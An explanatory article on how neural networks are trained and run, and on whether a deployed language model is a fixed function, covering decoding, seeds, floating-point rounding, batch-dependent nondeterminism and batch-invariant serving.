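# Trained neural networks as fixed functions, and what "emergence" means to their observers

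## How training produces weights and how a model then answers

An artificial neural network is a procedure that uses arithmetic and a large store of adjustable numbers to turn an input into an output. The input may be a photograph, a sound recording or a passage of text, once a program has converted it into numbers. The output may be a label, a forecast or the next word of a sentence. A computer, not a person, finds the adjustable numbers through training. It runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After many rounds, the developers usually stop, save the numbers and put the network into use. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are made this way.

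People disagree about what training produces. Some hold that a trained network is a fixed function, which always returns the same output for the same input, although a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. People also disagree about "emergence", a word researchers use for abilities that seem to appear in a network without anyone having put them there. Both disagreements depend on how training works and what happens when a trained model runs.

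### Weights, loss and gradient

A neural network consists of many small computing units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a separate number called a weight, and adds up the products. It usually then applies a simple further step, such as replacing a negative total with zero, and passes the result to the next layer. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) distinguishes weights from biases, which are constants that units add to their totals, and calls the two together "parameters". In common usage, "weights" covers both. Language models range from under a billion parameters to many trillions. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion.

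Training begins with random weights, so the first outputs are worthless. To improve them the training program needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. It also needs the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose a little while the others stayed put. A positive gradient means that raising the weight would make matters worse, so the weight should fall. Hence the update rule, known as gradient descent:

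new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small constant that the developers choose.

A model with one weight, w, is enough to show the whole procedure. Its output is w × x, and its training data is a single point, x = 2, with the right answer y = 6. The loss is the squared error, (wx − y)², and its gradient with respect to w is 2x(wx − y). Training starts with w = 1 and a learning rate of 0.05.

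The model's first output is 2, which is 4 too low, so the loss is 16. The gradient is 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16, and the rule gives w = 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. With this weight, the output is 3.6 and the loss is 5.76. The gradient is now 2 × 2 × (3.6 − 6) = −9.6, and the second step gives w = 1.8 + 0.48 = 2.28.

Suppose that training stops there. The model now multiplies any input by 2.28, so an input of 5 always gives 11.4. The calculation no longer uses the data point. A weight of 3 would have fitted the data exactly and given 15. Further steps would have moved w towards 3, each covering 40% of the remaining distance. Because training stopped early, the remaining error stays in the model. With a learning rate of 0.25, w would instead have gone from 1 to 5 on the first step, back to 1 on the second, and so on forever.

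Training a large network uses essentially the same rule, but changes billions of weights at each step. The backpropagation algorithm computes all the gradients in one pass, from the last layer back to the first. Each update uses a small sample of the data, since going through all of it every time would take far too long. Most developers also use a refined version of the rule that keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients.

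A language model is trained on text, which a program first cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin define the loss as the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual next token. A probability of 0.67 gives a loss of about 0.4, and a probability of 0.09 gives a loss of about 2.4. The program then moves on one position and supplies the true token, regardless of what the network predicted. Since the text itself supplies the correct next token, nobody has to label it, which makes it practical to train on trillions of tokens.

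### From pretraining to a released checkpoint

Developers call this first and longest stage pretraining. It yields a base model, which is good at continuing text but poor at doing what a user asks. In an example Jurafsky and Martin give from early work on OpenAI's GPT models, a model asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old produced a similar request about the theory of gravity. That is a reasonable continuation of the text, but it doesn't answer the request. Later stages of training, collectively called post-training, address this problem by adjusting the same weights further.

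Supervised fine-tuning comes first. The developers collect instructions paired with good responses and continue training the model on them to predict the next token. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes this as identical to pretraining except for a much smaller and better dataset. That is nearly right, but in the version that Jurafsky and Martin describe, the loss counts only the tokens of the response, not those of the instruction. Preference tuning then uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and adjusts the weights to make the better response more probable and the worse one less probable. The preferred response need not be good, and in one widely used dataset the preferred answer to a question about whether ketchup is a smoothie is false.

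In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model generates its own attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem, instead of imitating a supplied text. A program checks the results, and the update makes outputs like the rewarded ones more probable.

The stages of training differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage then used 100 billion selected tokens, heavy in code and mathematics, and the next stage trained on long documents for 50 or 100 billion tokens. Post-training came last and consisted of fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, and about 47 of those days came before post-training.

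During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights at one moment. A checkpoint is the only product of training needed to answer questions. Resuming training also requires the running averages that the update rule keeps. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) restarted the training of a small, older Olmo model from a checkpoint that the Allen Institute had published. That checkpoint contained both the weights and the running averages, and the file's address includes the step number, 1,907,359. The new runs saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates in midtraining and fine-tuning, every 500 in preference tuning and every 200 in reinforcement learning.

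Developers can train several models from one checkpoint. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared three models that start from the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base: one trained for explicit reasoning, one trained for conversation, and one trained directly with reinforcement learning, without any fine-tuning first. The three share an architecture and nearly all of their training history, but they are different models because their weights differ.

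Developers use scaling laws to help decide how large to make a model and how long to train it. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's average prediction error to its size, the amount of training data or the computing power used to train it. Jurafsky and Martin cite a well-known scaling result from 2022, which says that a developer with four times the computing power should roughly double both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens.

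### One call to a language model

Running a trained model on an input is called inference. Suppose a user types "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" into a chat window. The software joins a system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer that the user normally does not see), any earlier conversation and the question, in that order, to form the context. A program splits the context into tokens and replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary. In English, most tokens are whole words. Other languages tend to need more tokens, and Jurafsky and Martin count 27 in a German title of 12 words.

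The network uses each token number to look up a list of numbers stored in its weights, then passes these lists through its layers. An operation called attention updates the list at each position using the lists at earlier positions, so the result at the last position reflects the whole context. The network uses that result to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

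Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy example with a customer-service model. The network reduces the context "refund order please" to two numbers, 1.0 and 0.5. The candidate token for looking up the order has two weights, 2.0 and 1.0. Multiplying each number by the corresponding weight and adding the results gives this token a score of 2.5. The candidate for denying the request has weights of −1.0 and 0.0, which give a score of −1.0. A different context would produce a different pair of numbers and therefore different scores, but the candidates' weights would stay the same.

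Scores can be negative and do not add up to one, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. For three candidate tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their total is 11.11, and the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The temperature is a setting that divides every score before this step. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the leading token and a high one spreads it out, as the same three scores show (rounding makes some rows add up to slightly more than one):

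| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The order of the candidates is the same in every row. The network's part in the step is now over, and a separate, much simpler piece of software, the decoder, chooses one of the candidates.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it involves no randomness. Software that offers a temperature of zero generally uses greedy decoding for that setting, because sampling divides by the temperature and dividing by zero is impossible. Greedy decoding tends to produce dull, repetitive text. In Hugging Face's *Text generation strategies*, a guide to a popular software library, a small model using greedy decoding continues "I look forward to" with "seeing you all again!" followed by nothing but line breaks.

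Most chatbots therefore sample, which means choosing each token with the probability the model gave it. The decoder draws a random number between 0 and 1. In the example, a number below 0.67 selects the first token, one from there to 0.91 selects the second, and anything higher selects the third. Many systems first discard the least likely tokens, because a vocabulary contains so many of them that sampling would otherwise pick one fairly often.

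The draws look random but come from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that produces a long, irregular sequence of numbers from a starting number called the seed. The same seed produces the same sequence, so if the probabilities are also the same, the decoder makes the same choices. Hugging Face's guide sets the seed to 0 before its sampling example for this reason.

However the decoder chooses a token, the software appends it to the context and runs the network again on the longer text. If the first token of the answer is "Charles", then "Darwin" becomes very probable as the second. The process repeats until the decoder picks a special token that marks the end of the response. A long answer may take thousands of passes through the network, and one different choice near the beginning changes the context for every later pass. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens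 allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations of 20 tokens.

In an ordinary call, the software computes no gradient and changes no weight. It has no correct answer to compare the output with, so it has no loss from which to calculate an update. Programmers usually turn off gradient calculation to save memory, using a setting such as *no_grad* in PyTorch, a library that many developers use to build networks. PyTorch's *inference_mode* removes some further bookkeeping. Neither setting turns off dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero, so programmers have to disable it separately before they put a model into service.

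The choice of decoder and temperature does not change the weights either. The context varies from one call to the next, as do the intermediate values that the network computes from it, which the software discards when the conversation ends. A user who tells a chatbot that it did a good job adds a few tokens to the context but, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out, does not change the weights. Only further training would change them, and that would produce a new checkpoint.

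## The view that a trained model is a fixed function

In mathematics, a function assigns exactly one output to each input. A trained model seems to fit this definition clearly. Training produces a file of weights and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input, and ordinary use changes neither. People who hold the fixed-function view conclude that the model never varies, and that any variation in a chatbot's answers must come from elsewhere. How far they are right depends on what they mean by "the model".

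### The model, the text and the product

In the narrowest sense, a language model is only a function that maps a context to next-token probabilities. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) treats the chatbot as something programmers build on top of this function. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) objects to the common phrase "predict the next best word" because the model does not identify a best word, and choosing one is a separate decision with its own standard of success.

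The text a user reads also depends on the decoder, which can produce different sentences from the same probabilities on different runs. A product such as ChatGPT adds standing instructions, filters, stored notes about the user, and tools such as web search.

A copyright dispute shows why the distinction matters. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, report that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, under greedy decoding, produced a nearly verbatim copy of the first Harry Potter novel. The same prompt gave the same output on each type of hardware they tried. On their account, the trained model is a fixed distribution, and outputs vary because of how the decoder uses it. They add that the model is fixed at the moment someone uses it, though later training can still change it. A company could build a product on this model and add a filter that blocks the novel. The weights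 would then encode the book, but no customer would see it. Courts have only begun to consider whether a model can itself be a copy. In 2025 a Munich court found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of certain song lyrics, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy.

### Formal statements of the view

Hydari and Iqbal extend the idea from the probabilities to the text. Let S stand for everything the system has to work with, P for the model's probabilities, D for the decoder and Y for the output. Before anyone sets the pseudo-random generator, the output is a random draw:

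Y ~ D(P(· | S))

Let R be the generator's internal state. Once R has a definite value, and the weights, settings and hardware conditions stay the same, the output is an ordinary function of its inputs:

Y = D(P(· | S), R)

Their argument for this uses two copies of a model with the same weights, the same context and random number generators in the same state. Both copies therefore pick the same first token. After each copy appends that token, the contexts are still equal and the generators have advanced by the same amount, so the next token must also match, and so must every one after it. An accompanying script loads two copies of GPT-2, a small older model, on an ordinary processor and samples 40 tokens from each at a temperature of 0.8. With a shared seed, the two texts should be identical.

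A more detailed formula comes from engineers who want servers to give repeatable answers. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *DETENT*, write a request's output as

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

The letters have the following meanings:

- x is the prompt and s is the sampling seed.
- M is the model's code and weights.
- D is the deployment, which includes the serving software, the type of processor and the way the work is divided among processors. (It is unrelated to the decoder D above.)
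- T is a set of values, chosen before the server starts, that settles which low-level arithmetic routines it will use. It is not the temperature.
- B is the state of the batch, meaning the other requests running at that moment, the request's place among them and how much of its prompt the server has already processed.

Xin and colleagues assume that each output mathematically depends only on its own request, so B should make no difference. On real servers, B often changes the output because of rounding and batching.

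Listing more inputs to the function makes the claim more likely to be true but less informative. If everything that affects the output counts as an input, the claim holds for nearly any computer program, and also for a roulette wheel, whose result is a function of its starting position, the speed of the ball and the state of the air. The claim that weights and context determine the probabilities is informative because it names two things that a person can save and reuse.

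*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) raises roughly this difficulty. A faithful deterministic account would have to specify how the particular random number generator works and how the software sets its seed. *Heads or Tails* (2025) instead treats the random number as one more input. The two descriptions are compatible. Someone trying to reproduce a run needs the deterministic one, while probabilities are more useful to a user who cannot see the seed.

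The deterministic description also works fairly well in practice. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) had a verifier recheck a provider's output using the same seed, and more than 98% of tokens matched. The verifier checked each token given the provider's earlier tokens, so the figure applies to individual tokens, not whole answers. Small numerical differences account for the mismatches.

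### Why a conversation does not break the view

When a chatbot recalls a name from ten minutes earlier, it is usually because the software has sent it the name again, not because the model has changed. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, describes the service as stateless, meaning that the programmer's software sends the full conversation with every request. The function stays the same while its input grows. According to the guide, a programmer can also write Claude's earlier answers, and the model continues from the invented history as it would from a real one with the same tokens. A newer option, still in beta, lets the service keep the transcript so that each request carries only the new message, but the model still needs the transcript as input.

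Servers also keep a key-value cache between tokens. For each position in the context, attention computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which later positions use. Each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, so adding text at the end doesn't change the earlier keys and values. The server stores them in the cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token.

The cache holds nothing that the weights and the context do not already determine. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) rebuilt missing keys and values from other intermediate results of the same calculation. For 500 tokens in the largest model tested, rebuilding them took about a sixth of the time needed to copy them from memory. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* states that a response is identical with or without its cache, which the service uses only when the opening part of a prompt exactly matches an earlier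 one. This must be true in exact arithmetic. But *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) found that, with the 16-bit numbers common in practice, cached and uncached runs add numbers in different orders, so they round differently and can produce different tokens.

A conversation therefore carries forward only text. For a model that can read at most L tokens, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* defines the state as the last L tokens. At each step, the oldest token drops out and a new one joins the end. Only the choice of the new token involves chance. Even when a model improves at a task by reading examples, the examples are part of this text and the weights stay the same.

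### An agent as a state machine

An agent is a program that uses a model's output to take actions, observes the results and calls the model again. Hydari and Iqbal describe it as a state machine, a system that is in one state at a time and moves to the next according to a rule. Their example is a customer-service agent handling a disputed refund. Its state has five parts: the goal of resolving the dispute, the conversation so far, retrieved material such as the refund policy and account history, the available tools, and the environment, which includes the order database, the clock and the queue of waiting customers.

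In each round the software builds a context from the state, and the model and decoder produce text. A parser turns the text into an action, such as looking up the order. The database or other tool returns a result, and the software adds it to the state.

Small differences can grow quickly in this loop. In the toy calculation, looking up the order has a probability of 0.64, passing the case to a human 0.20, asking for clarification 0.14 and denying the request 0.02. Greedy decoding always looks up the order. Sampling passes about one case in five to a human, and in those cases the sampled run then has a different context from the greedy run, produces different results and may end differently for the customer.

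Hydari and Iqbal sort the places where variation can appear into six layers. Applied to the refund case, they look like this:

| Layer | What may differ in the refund case | What a matching rerun needs |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | The sampler picks escalation instead of an order lookup | The same seed, context and settings |
| Computation and serving | Two nearly tied actions change places | Control over the server's routines and batching |
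| Building the context | A search retrieves another version of the refund policy | A saved copy of the context |
| Parsing and control | A malformed tool call leads to a retry | The same parser, rules and timing |
| Tools and environment | The database now lists the parcel as delivered | Recorded tool results |
| Business outcome | The customer does or does not get the money | No direct control, only records and review |

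Only the decoding layer contains a deliberate random draw. A seed makes that draw repeatable, but a warehouse can still update its database between runs. The fixed-function view still holds for each step of the agent if the database counts as an input. However, nobody can keep that input constant outside a test environment, so the view is correct but of little practical use for a working product.

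### Fixed does not mean predictable

Simple deterministic programs can be hard to predict. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each either 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, so an eight-entry table defines the whole program, and there are 256 such tables.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trained language models to take a random row of 64 cells and predict its state 48 steps later. They compared three cellular automaton rules, all equally short and deterministic. The models quickly learned rule 15, which produces regular, repeating patterns, and improved slowly on rule 54, which produces a mixture of order and disorder. They made no progress on rule 30.

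The physicist Stephen Wolfram used the term "computational irreducibility" for cases that seem to allow no shortcut. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) defines these as cases where the only way to know the state after n steps is to run all n steps. This is too strict if taken literally, because another program might reach the same result by a slightly different route that is no quicker. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) points out that a better definition has to specify how different the steps may be, and *Free agency and determinism* (2021) notes that Wolfram offered no exact formalisation. The idea is therefore easier to illustrate than to prove for a given system. Philosophers use a similar idea when they call a property "weakly emergent", meaning that it follows from the rules but can be derived only by running them.

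*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) gives a related proof for language models. It uses a Lag system, an old model of computation that works on a string of symbols. At each step, the system reads the first two symbols, adds one or two symbols at the far end according to a rule, and moves one place along. One set of 1,857 rules can imitate a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any algorithm. With a particular system prompt, a version of Llama 4 with greedy decoding and unchanged weights applied all 1,857 rules correctly. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) had earlier shown the same for Gemini 1.5 Pro with 2,027 rules.

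The proof requires the model to be a fixed function, because one correct answer per rule is enough only if the model gives the same answer every time the rule comes up. Yet the resulting process is unpredictable in a strict sense. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program and input, whether a run will ever finish, and this applies to any system that can run every program.

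The result holds only if a string can grow without limit outside the model's context window. In an ordinary chat the window is finite, so greedy decoding in exact arithmetic must eventually stop or repeat itself, though perhaps only after an enormous number of steps. Lewandowski and colleagues also obtained universality from untrained networks with random weights, after training a separate code to translate the symbols, so universality does not come from training the network. In their account, training makes the computer easier to program, so that a request in plain English can do what would otherwise take a peculiar code.

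### From "only a function" to "nothing new"

A trained model cannot store a separate answer for every context, because the 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of 20 tokens that Hydari and Iqbal counted far outnumber the weights of any model. Models do store some texts, as the Harry Potter case shows. Some people argue that a fixed function can only give back what its makers put in, but this would not follow even if a model were purely a lookup table. The Lag system is only a table of 1,857 short entries, and repeated use of the table can carry out calculations whose results nobody has written down.

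Information theory allows a more careful version of the argument. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, and applying a deterministic function f to data X provably cannot increase the data's entropy: H(f(X)) ≤ H(X). It seems to follow that a frozen model's output contains no information beyond what is in the weights, the prompt and the seed.

The theorem is correct, but Finzi and colleagues show that it does not account for discovery, because its measure of information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess from only the rules and games against itself. The rules and the learning procedure fit into a short program, so by this measure the trained weights contain almost nothing new, although AlphaZero plays better than any person. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out the best move in every position from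 the rules alone. Anyone else gains new knowledge by working out what the rules imply. The same reasoning applies after training, when a frozen model works through a long calculation.

Finzi and colleagues also prove a version for observers with limited time. A good pseudo-random generator stretches a seed of k bits into n bits. An observer with unlimited time sees only k bits of information in the result, but one with limited time faces nearly n bits of uncertainty. The extra information is noise, as with rule 30. They therefore define a second quantity, "epiplexity", to measure the structure that a limited observer can learn. They estimate that rule 54 produces a good deal of it and rule 30 almost none, though both are deterministic.

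The argument does hold for facts that the weights and context don't determine. If neither contains any information about how a coin landed this morning, the model can only guess, however much it calculates. The result has to be in the context, which in practice means that a user mentions it or a tool looks it up.

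## The view that deployed models are not deterministic in practice

Commercial services can return different text for the same prompt even when a programmer sets the temperature to zero. That setting selects greedy decoding, which should make a model with frozen weights give the same output every time. In September 2025, Anthropic warned in its developer reference that even at a temperature of 0.0 the results "will not be fully deterministic", and people who run open models on their own hardware see similar variation. For anyone who relies on repeatable answers, the fixed-function view seems to describe the model in theory but not as they use it.

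### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. The format can hold both very large and very small numbers, but the computer has to round the result of nearly every operation.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1234, which it rounds to 1230. Adding the other 4 gives 1234 again, so the result is still 1230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which it rounds to 1240:

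(1230 + 4) + 4 = 1230

1230 + (4 + 4) = 1240

Floating-point addition is not associative, which means that grouping the numbers differently can change the total, unlike in exact arithmetic. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to the exact answer of zero.

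Three digits is realistic, because many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format accurate to between two and three decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which bfloat16 stores as exactly 1. A 32-bit format, accurate to about seven digits, stores it with an error of less than one part in ten million.

### How other users' requests change an answer

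Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition, but it does not explain why that order would change between two identical requests. The usual explanation is "concurrency plus floating point". Language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which divide work among many cores. If each core added its share to a running total as soon as it finished, the order would depend on which core finished first. Yuan and colleagues, for example, attribute the order to how a GPU schedules its work.

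Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for ordinary inference. The lab multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, using floating-point numbers and many cores, and every result was bitwise identical. Cores can add to a shared total in order of arrival only through an operation called an atomic add, and a language model's calculations during inference typically contain none. There are usually enough separate sums that each core can compute whole sums on its own. When several cores share a sum, the software combines their partial results in a fixed order.

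He traces the variation to the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together because a GPU works most efficiently on many at once. The size of the batch depends on how many people are using the service at that moment, and the software divides up the additions in a way that is fast for that size.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORUN*, illustrate this with a request that needs the sum of four numbers, on a processor with two cores. When the request is alone, the software gives two numbers to each core, so that neither sits idle, and then adds the two parts. When four requests arrive together, both cores have enough to do without splitting any sum, and one core adds all four numbers from left to right. If the numbers are 1230, 1, 4 and 4, and the computer again keeps three digits, the results differ:

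- Alone: (1230 + 1) + (4 + 4) = 1230 + 8 = 1240
- In a batch of four: ((1230 + 1) + 4) + 4 = 1230

Engineers call a calculation batch-invariant if a request's output is the same, to the last bit, whichever other requests share its batch. Standard serving software generally lacks this property, so the same prompt and weights can produce numerically different outputs in different batches.

Most of these differences don't change the output text, because greedy decoding uses only the most probable token at each step. They can change it when the top two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model in one configuration gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another configuration, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore picked different words, and the two runs had different contexts from then on.

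In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much such probabilities vary. They placed test questions in batches with randomly chosen other questions, ran each configuration 50 times and recorded the ten most probable tokens at every step. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. Nearly all the variation was in probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9.

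The softmax function accounts for this pattern, since the scores that go into it varied by similar amounts throughout. With only two candidates, the probability p of the first depends on the gap d between their scores:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A small change in d changes p by about p(1 − p) times that amount. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. If rounding widens the gap d by 0.1, a probability of 0.5 rises to 0.525, while one of 0.99 rises only to 0.991.

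Fu and colleagues found similar variation in four models from different companies, on four kinds of processor, and in versions of one model ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. This suggests that some models give less repeatable answers than others mainly because their top choices for the next token are more often nearly tied, or because their answers are longer.

### How often the text changes

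Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 distinct texts of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the physicist's date of birth. At token 103, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The lab then replaced the standard kernels (the small programs that each carry out one operation on a GPU) with batch-invariant ones, and all 1,000 texts were identical.

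Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, but in other tasks a different token can lead to a different answer. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters under greedy decoding in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, varied most. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations. The length of its answer to the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. For the two models that do not reason at length, the standard deviations were under 2 points for accuracy and about 120 to 210 tokens for length.

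The 9-point figure partly reflects the small test, in which a single problem is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1 point. But when the model ran in bfloat16, more than 90% of its answers to those 500 problems diverged somewhere between configurations. With 32-bit arithmetic, only 2.2% did, and on the 30 competition problems neither the accuracy nor the length of the answers varied. The order of addition can still vary at higher precision, but the rounding errors are so small that they rarely reverse a near-tie.

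The two groups report opposite effects of batch size. Yuan and colleagues found that probabilities varied more in smaller batches, while Fu and colleagues found that they varied more in larger ones. The results may conflict because the experiments measured different things. Yuan and colleagues held the batch size fixed and changed the number of GPUs, while Fu and colleagues used a single GPU and changed the other questions in the batch.

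In a test closer to the experience of ordinary users, Xin and colleagues varied only the load on a server. They gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model eight at a time, then 64 at a time, then all at once. With standard settings and greedy decoding, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so about as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Someone who looks only at average scores could miss the effect, but a student who asked one of those 33 questions might get a right or wrong answer depending on how busy the server was.

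Image generators give especially clear evidence that the variation is not random noise. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, fixed the prompt and seed and generated images from six models, both singly and in batches. When they repeated a run exactly, including the other requests in the batch, every image was identical to the last bit. But all 100 images from one model, Emu3.5, differed between single and batched runs. Most batched images were different but equally good, though some that contained digits, such as scoreboards, were visibly worse. The size of the effect depends on the model and the number format. HiDream-O1 produced the same images singly and in batches in bfloat16, but not in an 8-bit floating-point format.

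### What counts as the input

Whether a server is deterministic depends on what counts as its input. If the input is the whole set of requests and how they are grouped, the server is deterministic, because the same input always gives the same outputs. But each user controls only one of those requests. The others vary, so the same prompt can give that user different answers for no visible reason. Thinking Machines Lab accepts both descriptions, calling the server's calculation deterministic and its results nondeterministic for every user.

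The fixed-function view therefore holds if the batch counts as an input, as it does in the formula that Xin and colleagues use. But a user can't resend the batch the way they can resend a seed, because nobody outside the company can see which other requests were in it or arrange for the same requests to arrive together again.

Other requests normally affect an answer only through the size of the batch and how the software divides it up, not through their content, so no information passes from one user's conversation to another's. Xin and colleagues mention one exception, in which some servers use 8-bit numbers and calculate a single scaling factor from the values in the whole batch. One user's request can then affect how coarsely the computer rounds the numbers in another's, so the output no longer depends only on its own request, even in principle.

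### Whether better engineering removes the problem

A defender of the fixed-function view can reply that these are faults in software, and that neural networks do not require the order of addition to vary. If the software adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch, a request's output no longer depends on the other requests processed with it.

When attention has to combine 1,000 earlier positions, standard software might split them into four groups of 250 to keep four cores busy, and into a different number of groups when the load changes. Thinking Machines Lab's batch-invariant version always uses groups of 256, with a smaller one at the end, so it combines the positions in the same order each time. But a fixed scheme cannot be the fastest one for every batch.

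Developers have since used the idea in production models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes batch-invariant kernels for pretraining, post-training and inference. Two of these kernels handle attention. One processes each text within a single processing unit of the GPU, and the other spreads a text over several units when some would otherwise be idle. Both add the numbers in the same order, so switching between them doesn't change the result. According to the report, making text generation batch-invariant adds negligible overhead.

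Operators of open models can already make outputs independent of the batch. *Batch Invariance*, a page in the manual for the popular serving program vLLM, describes a mode that does this. As of November 2026, the mode is in beta and off by default. SGLang, a rival program, has a similar mode. Both modes are slow because they replace many fast kernels with a few batch-invariant ones.

Two systems from 2026 avoid most of this slowdown. CORUN relies on most standard kernels giving a request the same result at any position in a batch, as long as the batch shape stays the same. It processes each prompt separately, then pads every batch to one fixed size with dummy entries while the model generates its answers. DETENT, which Xin and colleagues released in November 2026, is based on the observation that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the serving software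 switches between kernels as the batch changes. DETENT analyses the switching rules and fixes in advance the few values that make the choice of kernel depend on the batch.

The tests behind the following figures used different models and hardware, so they give only a rough comparison:

| Method | Cost compared with standard serving |
|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic throughout (Yuan and colleagues) | About twice the memory and time |
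| First batch-invariant kernels (Thinking Machines Lab) | 42 to 55 seconds for 1,000 short answers, against 26 |
| Deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, as measured by Xin and colleagues | 1.67 to 10.3 times the time per token |
| CORUN (Zhao and colleagues) | 32.6 milliseconds per generation step, against 19.4 |
| DETENT (Xin and colleagues) | 1.04 to 1.17 times the time per token |

Yuan and colleagues also propose a variant of their remedy that stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit arithmetic, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverge.

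DETENT's low overhead depends on tuning it for the expected traffic. In the worst mismatch that Xin and colleagues measured, a server tuned for short chats took 4.17 times as long to process long documents as a server tuned for them. The guarantees of repeatability also hold only within one deployment. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes in hardware, software version, number format, and the number of GPUs that share the model, since any of these can alter the arithmetic. A provider that spreads its traffic over several kinds of chip would therefore need more than batch invariance to make a model's outputs repeatable.

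The engineering reply is therefore largely right. Operators choose to let a model's output depend on other users' requests because this makes the service faster, and by late 2026 the slowdown from avoiding this dependence had fallen from severalfold to a few per cent in favourable cases. But most operators still don't avoid it, so the critics are right about the services that people actually use.

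### Why rounding can ruin a training run

Reinforcement learning gives developers a stronger reason to accept the drawbacks of deterministic computation. A serving program generates the model's attempts at a task. To work out how to change the weights, a separate training program has to recalculate the probability of every token in those attempts. The two programs use the same weights but round differently, partly because the server generates text one token at a time and the trainer processes it all at once. When Xin and colleagues compared standard programs, between 1.0% and 47.7% of the tokens had exactly the same probability in both.

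The usual update rule assumes that the attempts came from the model it is adjusting, a condition researchers call "on-policy". With mismatched rounding, the attempts come from a slightly different distribution, so each update is slightly wrong. The updated weights then produce the next attempts, so the errors can build up.

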